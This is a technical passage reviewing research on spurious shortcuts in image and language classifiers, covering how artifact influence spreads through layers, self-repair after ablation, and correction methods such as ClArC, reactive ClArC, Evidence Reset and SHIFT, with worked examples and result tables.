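The main experiments used two pretrained networks, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. On Waterbirds, the artifact was the entire background, and the paired image showed the same bird on a background of the opposite type. UrbanCars contains composite pictures of city and country cars with two artifacts, the background and an added object. Each artifact matches the car type in 95% of training images. Wang and Lu tested the two artifacts separately by swapping the background or deleting the object.

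| Dataset | Network | Locality fell first | Local control lost | Median depth of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

Depth runs from 0 at the earliest layer tested to 1 at the last, so the typical loss in ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds came around the seventh of its 12 blocks. The locality percentages cover only pairs in which both locality and control fell and did not recover. In most of these pairs, replacing the artifact's original positions still worked for some layers after the artifact had spread.

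The depth varied a lot between images. Averaged over the four combinations, about 7% of pairs never lost local control, and about 6% lost it too early for any useful correction.

The test guarantees some loss of control in ViT-B/16 because the method never replaces CLS, the only token that matters after the last block. But control disappeared several blocks earlier, which is informative because the test doesn't guarantee it. Control may have moved to CLS, as it seemed to in Huang and Chang's counting network.

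ResNet-50 has no such token, which makes its Waterbirds result more surprising. If the background fills 80% of the positions, the other 20%, which mostly show the bird, would have to carry about 80% of the background's effect. This is possible because each position deep in the network draws on a large part of the image, but such a strong claim needs an independent check.

To test whether the mask was too narrow, Wang and Lu widened it, which moved the loss of control to later layers but did not eliminate it. Neither swapping the background for another of the same type nor replacing random regions of equal size reproduced the pattern. However, the random-region control could not include images in which the background fills more than half the picture, because they have no region of equal size outside the background.

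The choice of paired image somewhat affected the depth at which control was lost. Wang and Lu compared backgrounds of the opposite type with backgrounds drawn regardless of type, using 2,312 images. The depths found with the two kinds of background had a rank correlation of 0.79, but they differed by more than a tenth of the network's depth for about 40% of images. Opposite-type backgrounds also have the drawback described earlier for recovery scores on Waterbirds, which is that an intervention that only cancels the background's influence may score just 0.5.

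An artifact's influence remains reversible even if the loss of local control is taken at face value. Replacing the *whole* activation at any layer with the one from the paired image would still give a withdrawability of 1. The experiments tested replacement only at the artifact's original positions.

### Correcting the activations early

If control fades with depth, corrections should work better in earlier layers. Wang and Lu tested this with a small additional network that fills in the artifact's positions from the surrounding activations. They applied it at every layer and, for each image, compared the best result before control was lost with the best result after.

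| Dataset | Network | Worst-group accuracy, before | Worst-group accuracy, after | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 86.7% | 7.4 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 95.0% | 86.4% | 8.6 |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 77.5% | 71.4% | 6.1 |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 79.4% | 72.4% | 7.0 |

The advantage of 6.1 to 8.6 points is probably an overestimate. Wang and Lu chose the best layers using the correct labels and the predictions on the paired images, which favors layers before the loss of control because there are usually more of them to choose from. They also trained the correction only at those layers, so it was less suited to later ones.

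A comparison that doesn't select the best layers gives similar results. One layer before the loss of control, the corrected prediction was right for 94.1% of images and the residual was 0.15. One layer after it, the corrected prediction was right for 89.2% and the residual was 0.30. The decline was gradual and late corrections still helped somewhat, which is another reason not to think of the loss of control as a point after which correction stops working.

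Evidence Reset turns this into a method for new images. The original classifier stays fixed. A second small network takes the image and the artifact's mask as input and selects either a layer to correct or no correction. If it selects a layer, the first small network fills in the masked activations there. The table averages the results over ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16.

| Correction | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, NCR | UrbanCars, worst group | UrbanCars, NCR |
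|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 0.89 | 47.7% | 0.92 |
| Remove the artifact from the image | 85.7% | 0.36 | 63.8% | 0.41 |
| Correct every image at the same layer | 91.4% | 0.27 | 73.9% | 0.30 |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 0.14 | 77.3% | 0.17 |
| Use the layer the full measurements favor | 94.8% | 0.09 | 79.1% | 0.12 |

Accuracy on images where the artifact agreed with the label fell slightly, from 98.1% to 97.2% on Waterbirds and from 98.3% to 96.5% on UrbanCars. Editing the image directly lowered it more, to 93.0% and 90.7%, respectively.

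Choosing the layer separately for each image added 2.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.4 on UrbanCars over the best single layer. Filling in the activations at a randomly chosen layer still gave 79.7% worst-group accuracy, averaged over both datasets, compared with about 62% without correction and 85.6% with Evidence Reset. So about three quarters of the improvement came from filling in the activations, and the rest came from choosing the layer.

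The residuals in the first row are odd because, by the formula, an unaltered classifier should have an NCR of almost exactly 1, not 0.89 or 0.92. A small constant that Wang and Lu add to the denominator could explain this if many predictions were extremely confident. The residuals are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for measuring exact shares of influence.

Inference Dynamics is a new preprint, and its method requires information that is often unavailable. Training requires paired images, and even after training, Evidence Reset requires a mask of the artifact for each new image. On Waterbirds, the mask comes from a bird outline supplied with the dataset. GroupDRO, a training method that focuses on the worst-performing group, reached 91.0% on Waterbirds and 68.9% on UrbanCars. It requires group labels during training but no masks afterwards.

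### How shortcuts form across layers during training

Wang and Lu followed an artifact through a trained network. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, asked which layers make a network perform worse when it trains on biased data. They divided each network into six blocks and trained pairs of networks in parallel, one on clean images and the other on the same images with a shortcut added. After every training step, they copied chosen blocks from one network into the other, so the remaining blocks had to adapt to them.

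Write $E(\text{front}, \text{back})$ for the error rate on clean test images when the front blocks and the back blocks learned from the data named. Tsoy and Konstantinov measured two effects of the front blocks:

$$\text{encoding} = E(\text{biased}, \text{biased}) - E(\text{clean}, \text{biased})$$

$$\text{forgetting} = E(\text{biased}, \text{clean}) - E(\text{clean}, \text{clean})$$

Encoding is the extra error caused when the front blocks make the shortcut easy for the later blocks to use. Forgetting is the error that remains even when the later blocks learn from clean data, because the front blocks have lost core evidence. Moving the boundary between front and later blocks back one block at a time, and dividing by the total increase in error, gives each block's share of that increase. The table shows results for ResNet-18 and DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, on Waterbirds with the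 background matching the label in nearly all biased images.

| Network and effect | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, encoding | 6.7% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 27.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-18, forgetting | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 28.6% | 67.0% |
| DeiT-Ti, encoding | 1.2% | 19.1% | 30.3% | 24.6% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-Ti, forgetting | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 5.6% | 23.0% | 68.6% |

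Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode spurious features and deep layers mostly forget core ones. Their table shows the forgetting in deep layers very clearly. It supports the claim about shallow layers less well, since the first block did little and ResNet-18 did its largest share of encoding in the fifth. Where encoding happened also depended on the type of shortcut. When the shortcut was a small digit in the corner of the image, DeiT-Ti did about 80% of its encoding in the second and third blocks. When it was a correlation between gender and hair color in photographs of faces, all four networks tested did about 60% in the fifth.

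The last block is only a linear layer, so its share of the artifact's effect is easy to interpret. Biased training raised ResNet-18's error on Waterbirds from 2.1% to 18.2%. About a third of that increase remained with five biased blocks and a last layer trained on clean data, while almost none remained with five clean blocks and a last layer trained on biased data.

No single block was responsible for the whole shortcut. With the corner digit, making one of ResNet-18's blocks clean prevented up to 66% of the extra error, and the six figures added up to 144%. Making one block biased caused at most 5% of the extra error, and those six figures added up to 11%. The blocks depend on each other, so adding up the effects of single changes doesn't give the effect of changing several blocks together.

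These results are about training, and the experiments did not ablate anything in a finished network, so they don't rule out a shortcut that forms across many blocks but passes through one narrow point when the network classifies an image. But the study makes it less likely that the same layer will be the right place to intervene for every artifact, because the dataset and the type of network together accounted for more than 80% of the variation in where encoding happened.

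### Compensation after an ablation

Ablating a component can cause later components to change their outputs in ways that partly restore the model's original output. This response is called compensation, or self-repair, and it differs from copies of an artifact, which exist before anyone intervenes. Suppose a component adds 3.0 to the wrong class's score. After its ablation, a later component adds 1.8 more than before, so the score falls by only 1.2. If the researcher holds the later component at its original value, the score falls by the full 3.0.

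The early evidence comes from language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer in models recalling facts, another compensated. They were surprised that this happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups. They also found late layers that make the model's most likely next word less likely.

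Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this from whole layers to single attention heads and from factual questions to ordinary training text. Self-repair occurred in several models, but it was imperfect and noisy, and its size varied from head to head. One cause was erasure, in which a later layer normally cancels part of what an earlier component writes, so ablating that component leaves less to cancel.

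Erasure can't explain why an artifact's effect survives an ablation. If a component adds 3.0 and a later layer cancels 1.8 of it, the artifact's net effect is 1.2. Ablating the component removes both the 3.0 and the cancellation, leaving zero. The output changes by only 1.2, which understates the component's direct contribution, but the artifact's effect is gone. A true backup, by contrast, restores the effect. To do so for a ruler, it must still receive information about the ruler by another route, which is possible only if the artifact had already spread or the ablation missed part of it.

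*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats ablations of a language model as points on a scale, where 1 leaves a signal intact, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. Unlike a single deletion, testing several strengths can distinguish a backup that switches on when the signal disappears from a component that always responds in proportion to it. In models for tabular data, *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) tracked performance through the layers after an ablation. Performance sometimes dropped sharply and then recovered, but in one of the models, TabPFN 2.5, it typically did not recover when early layers were ablated.

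The closest test in image classifiers comes from *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026). MambaVision combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the image patches as a sequence. Kousar and Zia ablated blocks by replacing their outputs with their averages, then measured accuracy on 50,000 ordinary photographs. In the smallest version of the model, the losses from ablating the six attention blocks one at a time added up to about 3.0 percentage points, while ablating all six together lowered accuracy by 20.6 points. For the six Mamba blocks, the figures were about 1.1 and 3.9 points.

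They repeated this with control disturbances of the same size, made by shuffling the numbers in each ablation's change to the activations. Together, the shuffled versions of the six attention ablations caused a drop of 7.8 points, even when all the blocks in a stage shared the same shuffle so that their disturbances could still add up. The large loss from the real ablations therefore depended on what the blocks had computed. But for single blocks, the shuffled and real ablations did nearly the same damage on average, so a small drop after ablating one block of MambaVision is weak evidence of what that block does.

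Kousar and Zia interpret the large losses from ablating blocks together as compensation between blocks, but they did not observe any later block changing in response to an ablation. Accuracy can drop in the same pattern without any such change. If the correct class leads by 1.0 and three blocks each contribute 0.4 to that lead, removing one or two leaves the prediction correct, and removing all three makes it wrong. The shuffled controls show that the content of the blocks matters, but they don't establish whether some blocks compensated after the ablation or all of them had been contributing from the start. The photographs also had no planted artifact.

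No published test seems to have examined whether later components in an image classifier restore a spurious artifact's influence after an ablation. Such a test would measure how much each later component adds to the class score before and after the ablation, then repeat the ablation with those components held at their original values. Until someone runs it, copies made before the ablation are the better-supported explanation when an artifact's influence survives.

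## Removals that also damage legitimate evidence

An ablation may remove every copy of an artifact, so that a ruler no longer affects the classifier's output, and still fail to restore accuracy. The ablated component may also have carried core evidence, so removing it discards some information about the lesion along with the ruler. Or the core evidence may survive, but the readout performs badly because the altered activations are unlike any it was trained on.

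### When the artifact and the core evidence overlap

In a simple example, the activation $z$ has two numbers and is $(0, 0)$ for a benign lesion without a ruler. A melanoma adds $c = (0.6, 0.8)$, and a ruler adds $2p$, where $p = (1, 0)$. Both $c$ and $p$ have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.6. The classifier computes the score $c \cdot z - 0.8$ and predicts melanoma if the score is positive, so a ruler raises the score by $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$.

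Projecting out the ruler direction changes what a melanoma adds to the activation:

$$c - (c \cdot p)\,p = (0.6,\; 0.8) - 0.6\,(1,\; 0) = (0,\; 0.8)$$

The squared length of this vector is 0.64, so 64% of the core signal's squared length remains. In general, the remaining share is 1 minus the squared cosine, so a cosine of 0.3 leaves 91% and a cosine of 0.9 leaves 19%.

| Image | Score before | Score after |
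|---|---|---|
| Benign, no ruler | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Benign, ruler | 0.4 (wrong) | −0.8 |
| Melanoma, no ruler | 0.2 | −0.16 (wrong) |
| Melanoma, ruler | 1.4 | −0.16 (wrong) |

The ruler no longer affects the score, so control is complete. But the classifier now makes two mistakes in these four cases instead of one, and both are missed melanomas.

Melanomas still score 0.64 higher than benign lesions, so lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4 would classify all four images correctly. A new threshold would help less with real, noisy images, because the two kinds of lesion are now 20% closer together and the noise in the remaining direction is as large as before. The filter-and-pattern correction described earlier would leave the melanoma signal intact in this example if both directions were accurate.

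The example also shows how an ablation creates unfamiliar activations. Before the projection, every image with 0.8 as its second number had at least 0.6 as its first. The projection sets the first number to 0, producing a combination that never occurred in training. A linear readout responds to this combination predictably, but a readout with several layers might respond unpredictably. Retraining the readout on the altered activations can distinguish this problem from a loss of core evidence. If accuracy returns, the core evidence was still there.

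### Class Artifact Compensation

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2022) introduced Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), an early family of corrections for image classifiers. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his questioner's body language, and researchers use the name for classifiers that get the right answer from an artifact.

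The projective form of the method needs no retraining. It takes a unit direction $v$ for the artifact and the average activation $\bar z^-$ of images without the artifact, and replaces each activation with

$$h(z) = z - v\,\big(v \cdot (z - \bar z^-)\big)$$

This sets the coordinate along $v$ to its artifact-free average and leaves every perpendicular direction alone. If the readout is linear, with weights $w$ and constant $b$, the correction amounts to a new linear readout:

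$$w' = w - (v \cdot w)\,v, \qquad b' = b + (v \cdot w)(v \cdot \bar z^-)$$

The choice of reference affects the predictions. In the ruler example, suppose half of the ruler-free images show melanomas. The average coordinate of the ruler-free images along $p$ is then 0.3, and setting every image's coordinate to that value gives melanomas a score of 0.02 and benign lesions a score of −0.62. All four predictions are correct, though melanomas are barely above the threshold. If only a tenth of the ruler-free images show melanomas, the reference is 0.06, melanomas score about −0.12, and the classifier misses them again. A good reference can undo the shift in scores but can't restore the lost part of the signal, so the scores of melanomas and benign lesions differ by 0.64 in either case.

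The other form, augmentative ClArC, instead adds the artifact to images of other classes, or to their activations, and continues training so that the artifact stops predicting the label. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains why only this form needs the extra training. If the artifact appears only with class A, the biased classifier and an ideal one agree on images without it, so moving every image to the artifact-free side leads to decisions that were already sound. But the biased classifier assigns class B images with the artifact to class A, so it needs further training to classify them correctly.

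That argument depends on the projection leaving artifact-free images almost unchanged. This holds only if those images do not vary along $v$, so the network must represent everything other than the artifact in directions perpendicular to $v$. Anders and colleagues call this a strong assumption.

### Correcting only when the artifact is present

Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption in *Reactive Model Correction* and found that it did not hold. In FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds, they added a green box to a third of the training images of one class and relabeled those images as the other class. In the trained ResNet18, images without the box still varied considerably along the green-box direction, and those of the other class had especially high values. On skin photographs, the direction for camera reflections also responded to pale skin and white patches,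 which may matter for the diagnosis.

A feature can be an artifact for one class and core evidence for another. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognizes horses by the striped hurdles they jump over. Suppressing stripes everywhere would help with horses but make zebras harder to recognize.

Their solution, reactive ClArC, applies the projection only when a condition holds. With an artifact detector $t(x)$ that outputs 1 if the artifact is present and 0 otherwise, the rule is

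$$h_r(z) = \begin{cases} h(z) & \text{if } t(x) = 1 \\ z & \text{if } t(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

Here, detecting the artifact triggers the correction. The detector and the correction can use different directions, such as a filter for detection and a pattern for correction. Another version triggers the correction when the classifier predicts a class associated with the artifact.

Bareeva and colleagues tried both forms on skin photographs, with directions for band-aids, skin markings and reflections. The table gives accuracy on images without artifacts and on a test set in which they added a reflection to every image. The reactive columns give results for the version that uses an artifact detector.

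| Network | Clean, uncorrected | Clean, projective | Clean, reactive | Reflection, uncorrected | Reflection, projective | Reflection, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% | 50.1% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| VGG16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% | 20.1% | 56.8% | 27.6% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 83.5% | 57.9% | 51.7% | 59.8% |

The projective form, which corrects every image, lowered accuracy on clean images by 16 to 34 points. The reactive form, which corrects only flagged images, avoided almost all of that loss but helped much less on images with reflections. In VGG16, it raised accuracy on those images by 7.5 points, compared with 36.7 for the projective form. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions for flagging an image sometimes miss one that needs correction. A missed detection leaves the artifact's whole effect in place, so for a reactive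 method the detector's hit rate at the chosen threshold matters more than its AUROC.

In ResNet18, even applying the correction to every image lowered accuracy on the images with reflections, so part of the problem was the correction itself, which no detector can fix.

In ResNet18, the projective correction for the green box raised accuracy on images with the box from 12.1% to 100%, but lowered it on clean images from 98.8% to 40.1%. The F1 scores, which drop when a classifier ignores a class, are exactly those of a network that assigns every image to the same class. All of the test images with a box seem to have belonged to that class, so the 100% is little evidence that the network could now ignore the box. The reactive version scored 97.6% on clean images and 97.0% on images with the box, but it may have worked by detecting the box and then always giving the same answer, which happened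 to be right. A test with boxes on both kinds of bird would have settled this.

Later methods still reflect the idea that some images are better left uncorrected. Wang and Lu's Evidence Reset, for example, includes the option of making no correction.

### Four medical datasets

Pahde and colleagues compared the two forms on four medical datasets in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (January 2025). They studied real artifacts in three of the datasets but corrected only artifacts they had planted, one in each dataset, because a planted artifact can be added to any test image.

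| Dataset | Task | Planted artifact | Real artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019, 25,331 skin photographs | Eight types of lesion | Black circle, as from a microscope, in 20% of melanomas | Rulers, band-aids, skin markings, reflections |
| HyperKvasir, 10,662 images of the digestive tract | Disease or no disease | Timestamp in 10% of images with disease | Insertion tubes |
| CheXpert, 28,878 chest X-rays | Enlarged heart or not | Extra brightness in 10% of images with an enlarged heart | Pacemakers |
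| PTB-XL, 21,837 heart recordings (ECGs) | 23 heart conditions | Constant signal in the first second of one channel, in 50% of recordings with a thickened left ventricle | None studied |

They trained VGG16, ResNet50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on each image dataset, and a one-dimensional network related to ResNet50 on the heart recordings. Although only a fifth of the melanoma images had a black circle, the networks learned to rely heavily on it. When they added a circle to every test image, VGG16 classified 88% of the non-melanoma lesions as melanoma, up from 4%.

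The next table shows accuracy on clean images and on the same test set with the artifact in every image.

| Artifact | Network | Clean, uncorrected | Clean, projective | Clean, reactive | Artifact, uncorrected | Artifact, projective | Artifact, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | VGG16 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Circle | ResNet50 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
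| Circle | ViT-B/16 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Timestamp | VGG16 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Timestamp | ResNet50 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Timestamp | ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Brightness | VGG16 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Brightness | ResNet50 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Brightness | ViT-B/16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

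In the two convolutional networks, the reactive correction recovered between 54% and 86% of the lost accuracy with almost no loss on clean images. Its trigger worked much better here than on the reflections, probably because planted artifacts are easy to detect. On images that contain the artifact, the two forms perform almost identically because they apply the same projection. The reactive form therefore protects clean images, but not the core evidence that the projection destroys in images with the artifact.

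The black circle in VGG16 is the clearest case of damage. The projection halved accuracy on clean images, from 0.85 to 0.42, and left it lower than on images with a circle (0.58). Both figures would have been close to 0.85 if the projection had removed only the circle's influence. If it had also damaged the core evidence equally in all images, the two figures would have been lower but equal. Since they differ, the circle still influenced the prediction by another route.

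Pahde and colleagues give another reason why accuracy stayed low on images with a circle. Editing a trained network can remove a bad strategy, but it doesn't let the network learn a better one. Their other results support this explanation, because a short round of training that penalized sensitivity along the artifact direction gave higher accuracy on artifact images than the reactive correction in all six convolutional cases. Accuracy reached 0.76 for the circle in ResNet50.

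The transformer failed differently. Its clean accuracy did not drop, but its accuracy with the artifact barely rose, so the projection seems to have removed little that mattered to the readout. Linear classifiers trained on the last layer detected the artifacts well, with AUROCs of 0.97 for the circle, 0.99 for the timestamp and 1.0 for brightness, so poor detection does not explain the failure. The training penalty reduced the measured sensitivity along the artifact direction to 0.00 for all three artifacts, yet accuracy with the artifact still did not get above 0.42. The artifact must have affected the output through something other than that direction.

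For the heart recordings, overall accuracy was a poor measure of harm. The planted signal lowered it only from 0.96 to 0.94, but the network wrongly reported a thickened left ventricle in 43% of the recordings without one, up from almost none. Both corrections cut this to 2% and returned accuracy to 0.96. This is the study's best result, and it shows that correcting along one direction can sometimes be enough.

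### Several artifacts at once

Real images often contain more than one artifact. In slides for *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li and colleagues contrast Waterbirds, where the background is the only planted shortcut, with ImageNet photographs of volleyballs, where both the background and other objects in the scene can reveal the label.

Projecting out several artifact directions removes the whole space they span, and the damage to core evidence adds up. Suppose ten artifact directions are perpendicular to each other and each has a cosine of 0.3 with the core direction. Removing one leaves 91% of the core signal's squared length, but removing all ten leaves $1 - 10 \times 0.09 = 10\%$.

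Bareeva and colleagues added up to ten kinds of background object to half the training images of one bird class out of ten, then suppressed the directions for all ten objects. Accuracy on clean images fell from 93.3% to 3.6% in ResNet18, from 91.8% to 4.6% in VGG16, and from 86.6% to 10.7% in EfficientNet-B0. Correcting only for the objects that a detector found in each image kept clean accuracy at 92.6%, 87.6% and 82.9%, respectively. But in EfficientNet-B0, accuracy on images that did contain the objects fell from 97.0% to 1.5%. The shortcut had contributed to the original 97.0%, since all of those birds belonged to the class that the objects indicated, but without the objects' directions the network could hardly recognize the birds at all.

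Removing one artifact can also make another more influential. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found this with existing methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts, both on ImageNet and on UrbanCars, a dataset they built for the purpose. They labeled every UrbanCars image for the type of car and for two artifacts, the background and an added object, so the two artifacts can be measured separately.

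If the method retrains the classifier, the reason is easy to see. Once the background stops being useful, the added object is the next-easiest way to predict the label, and training may put more weight on it. A projection without retraining can have the same effect if the artifacts' directions overlap. By the formula given earlier for a linear readout $r$, projecting out $v$ changes the effect of a second artifact $q$ from $r \cdot q$ to

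$$r \cdot q - (v \cdot q)(r \cdot v)$$

If $r \cdot q = 1$, $r \cdot v = 2$ and $v \cdot q = -0.4$, the second artifact's effect grows from 1 to 1.8. The first artifact had been partly cancelling the second, and the projection removed the cancellation.

The recovery score for one artifact can therefore look much better than the overall result. Suppose the car gives the correct class a lead of 1.0, a misleading background reduces that lead by 2.0, and a misleading object reduces it by another 0.8. A correction lowers the background's effect to 0.2 but raises the object's effect to 1.7.

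| Misleading artifacts in the image | Lead before | Lead after | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| Background | −1.0 | 0.8 | 0.90 |
| Object | 0.2 | −0.7 | −1.13 |
| Both | −1.8 | −0.9 | 0.32 |

A researcher who tested only the background would report a recovery of 0.90 and no harm to clean images. But the classifier gets two of the four cases wrong both before and after the correction. The correction removes the errors on images with a misleading background and introduces errors on images with a misleading object.

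Worst-group accuracy has the same limitation if a single artifact defines the groups. With two types of car, two backgrounds and two kinds of object, there are eight groups to check, and each additional artifact with two values doubles that number. Checking every combination is possible only for artifacts that someone has already found and labeled. Li and colleagues report that their method, Last Layer Ensemble, reduces reliance on several shortcuts without this side effect.

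## Choosing features by their effect on the output

Most of the removals described so far started by choosing a component that responds to the artifact. Researchers can instead rank components by how much each one changes the class score, which avoids ablating components the classifier ignores. But the components with the largest effects may carry core evidence.

### Two ways to rank the same features

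Ranking by activity looks only at how much a feature's average activation rises when the artifact is present. Ranking by effect also takes the readout into account. It uses the gradient $\nabla_z s$, which lists how fast a class score $s$ changes as each number in the activation changes. If feature $k$ goes from an activation of $a_k$ to $a_k'$, the estimated change in the score is

$$\hat E_k = (a_k' - a_k)\,(n_k \cdot \nabla_z s)$$

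The estimated effect on the score is the change in the feature's activation times the slope of the score along the feature's direction. For a linear readout, the gradient is $r$ and the estimate is exact.

Suppose a skin classifier outputs a melanoma score $s$ and has three SAE features with the activations below. The first two respond to rulers, and the third responds to an irregular lesion border.

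| Feature | Without ruler | With ruler | Slope of the score | Effect of adding the ruler | Effect of zeroing the feature on the ruler image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler edge | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Tick marks | 0.1 | 0.7 | 3.0 | +1.8 | −2.1 |
| Irregular border | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | −3.0 |

Ranking by activity puts the ruler edge first, although the classifier barely uses it. Zeroing the irregular border has the largest effect on the output, but ablating it would remove core evidence. Only the comparison between the two images singles out the tick marks. Without paired images, someone has to judge which influential features are legitimate.

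*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of estimate to search very large numbers of features. Estimating the effects of all the features takes two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas measuring them exactly takes a separate run of the network for each feature.

### When the estimate misleads

The estimate can miss a large effect completely because the gradient describes only small changes. Suppose a ruler feature has an activation of 4, but a later layer caps its contribution to the score at 1. Zeroing the feature lowers the score by 1. But a small change near an activation of 4 has no effect on the score, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both 0.

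Another estimate, based on a method called integrated gradients, takes more compute. It averages the gradient at several points between the old and new activations. With ten points at 0, 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 3.6, the gradient is 1 at the first three and 0 at the other seven. The average is 0.3, so the estimated effect is 0.3 × (0 − 4) = −1.2, which is close to the true value of −1.

Marks and colleagues found that the estimate that takes less compute was accurate for most SAE features in the language models they studied. It was too low in parts of the earliest layers, where many steps separate the feature from the output, so they used the version that takes more compute in their main experiments.

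Even exact ablation can miss an important feature. If two features each have an activation of 1, and a later layer limits their sum to 1, zeroing either one leaves the score unchanged, but zeroing both lowers it by 1. Ranking features by the effect of ablating each one alone would put both at the bottom.

### SHIFT: ranking by effect, then by human judgment

Marks and colleagues built a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming) around this ranking. They tested it on Bias in Bios, the collection of professional biographies mentioned earlier. The procedure was as follows:

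1. Train a linear classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses.
2. Estimate how much zeroing each SAE feature would affect the classifier's confidence in the training labels, and keep the features with large effects.
3. Have a person inspect the texts on which each remaining feature is active and the words it promotes, and mark the features that are irrelevant to the profession.
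4. Set the marked features to zero.
5. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased biographies with those features still switched off.

None of these steps uses examples of male nurses or female professors, so the method works even when gender perfectly predicts profession in the training data.

The team used two language models, the very small Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. Step 2 left 67 features for Pythia and 46 for Gemma, and the human judge marked 55 of Pythia's and 43 of Gemma's as irrelevant. The table shows results on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender columns show how often the prediction matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

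| Classifier | Pythia, profession | Pythia, gender | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, profession | Gemma, gender | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| After ablation | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| After retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

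By the recovery formula, ablation alone recovered 0.86 of the lost accuracy for Pythia but only 0.30 for Gemma. Gemma's classifier was still bad at recognizing professions, even though ablation removed almost all of its reliance on gender. The accuracy gap between people who fit the training pattern and people who break it reflects this reliance. On a balanced set, the gap is twice the amount by which the gender column exceeds 50%. For Gemma, it fell from about 64 percentage points to 3.

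Retraining fixed this, so the information about profession must have survived in the ablated activations. The original classifier had hardly relied on that information, and the ablation had switched off 43 of the 46 features with the largest effects. The published accuracies also imply that the ablated Gemma classifier correctly classified nearly everyone in one of the two pattern-breaking groups but only half of the other. A shifted threshold between the professions would produce that kind of imbalance.

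Retraining was also a severe test of the removal, because gender still predicted every training label. If gender had been easy to decode linearly from the ablated activations, the new classifier would probably have learned to use it again. Instead, the gap between the two kinds of people stayed at 4 to 5 points.

The control experiments show that the choice of features mattered a great deal. Ablating the same number of random SAE features changed almost nothing, although many of those features were probably inactive. Marks and colleagues also used the balanced labels to find the neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. Ablating those neurons raised Pythia's worst-group accuracy only to 41.5% and lowered Gemma's to 5.6%. Marks and colleagues explain that these neurons also helped to identify the profession.

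Choosing SAE features by an automatic ranking that used the balanced labels gave worst-group accuracies of 62.9% for Pythia and 56.7% for Gemma. The human judge, who did not have those labels, did better on Pythia and worse on Gemma. The judge therefore chose about as well as the ranking, at least in a task where the artifact was easy to recognize.

### Is Bias in Bios too easy?

English biographies reveal gender in words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs". A feature that merely detects one of these words could be enough to remove the bias. If so, the experiment would provide little evidence that SAEs can isolate abstract concepts.

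Karvonen and colleagues tested SHIFT on Pythia with SAEs at different places in the model. Their table includes the embedding, where the model looks up a vector for each word or word fragment before any layer processes the text.

| SAEs used for the ablation | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Embedding and layers 0 to 4 | 88% |
| Embedding only | 86% |
| Layers 0 to 4 only | 84% |
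| One SAE of a newer type (TopK), layer 4 | 90% |

The embedding alone gave nearly the full benefit, which supports the objection. Instead of using an SAE, critics of the experiment deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the training biographies. A classifier that read an early layer and was trained on the edited text also made accurate and nearly unbiased predictions.

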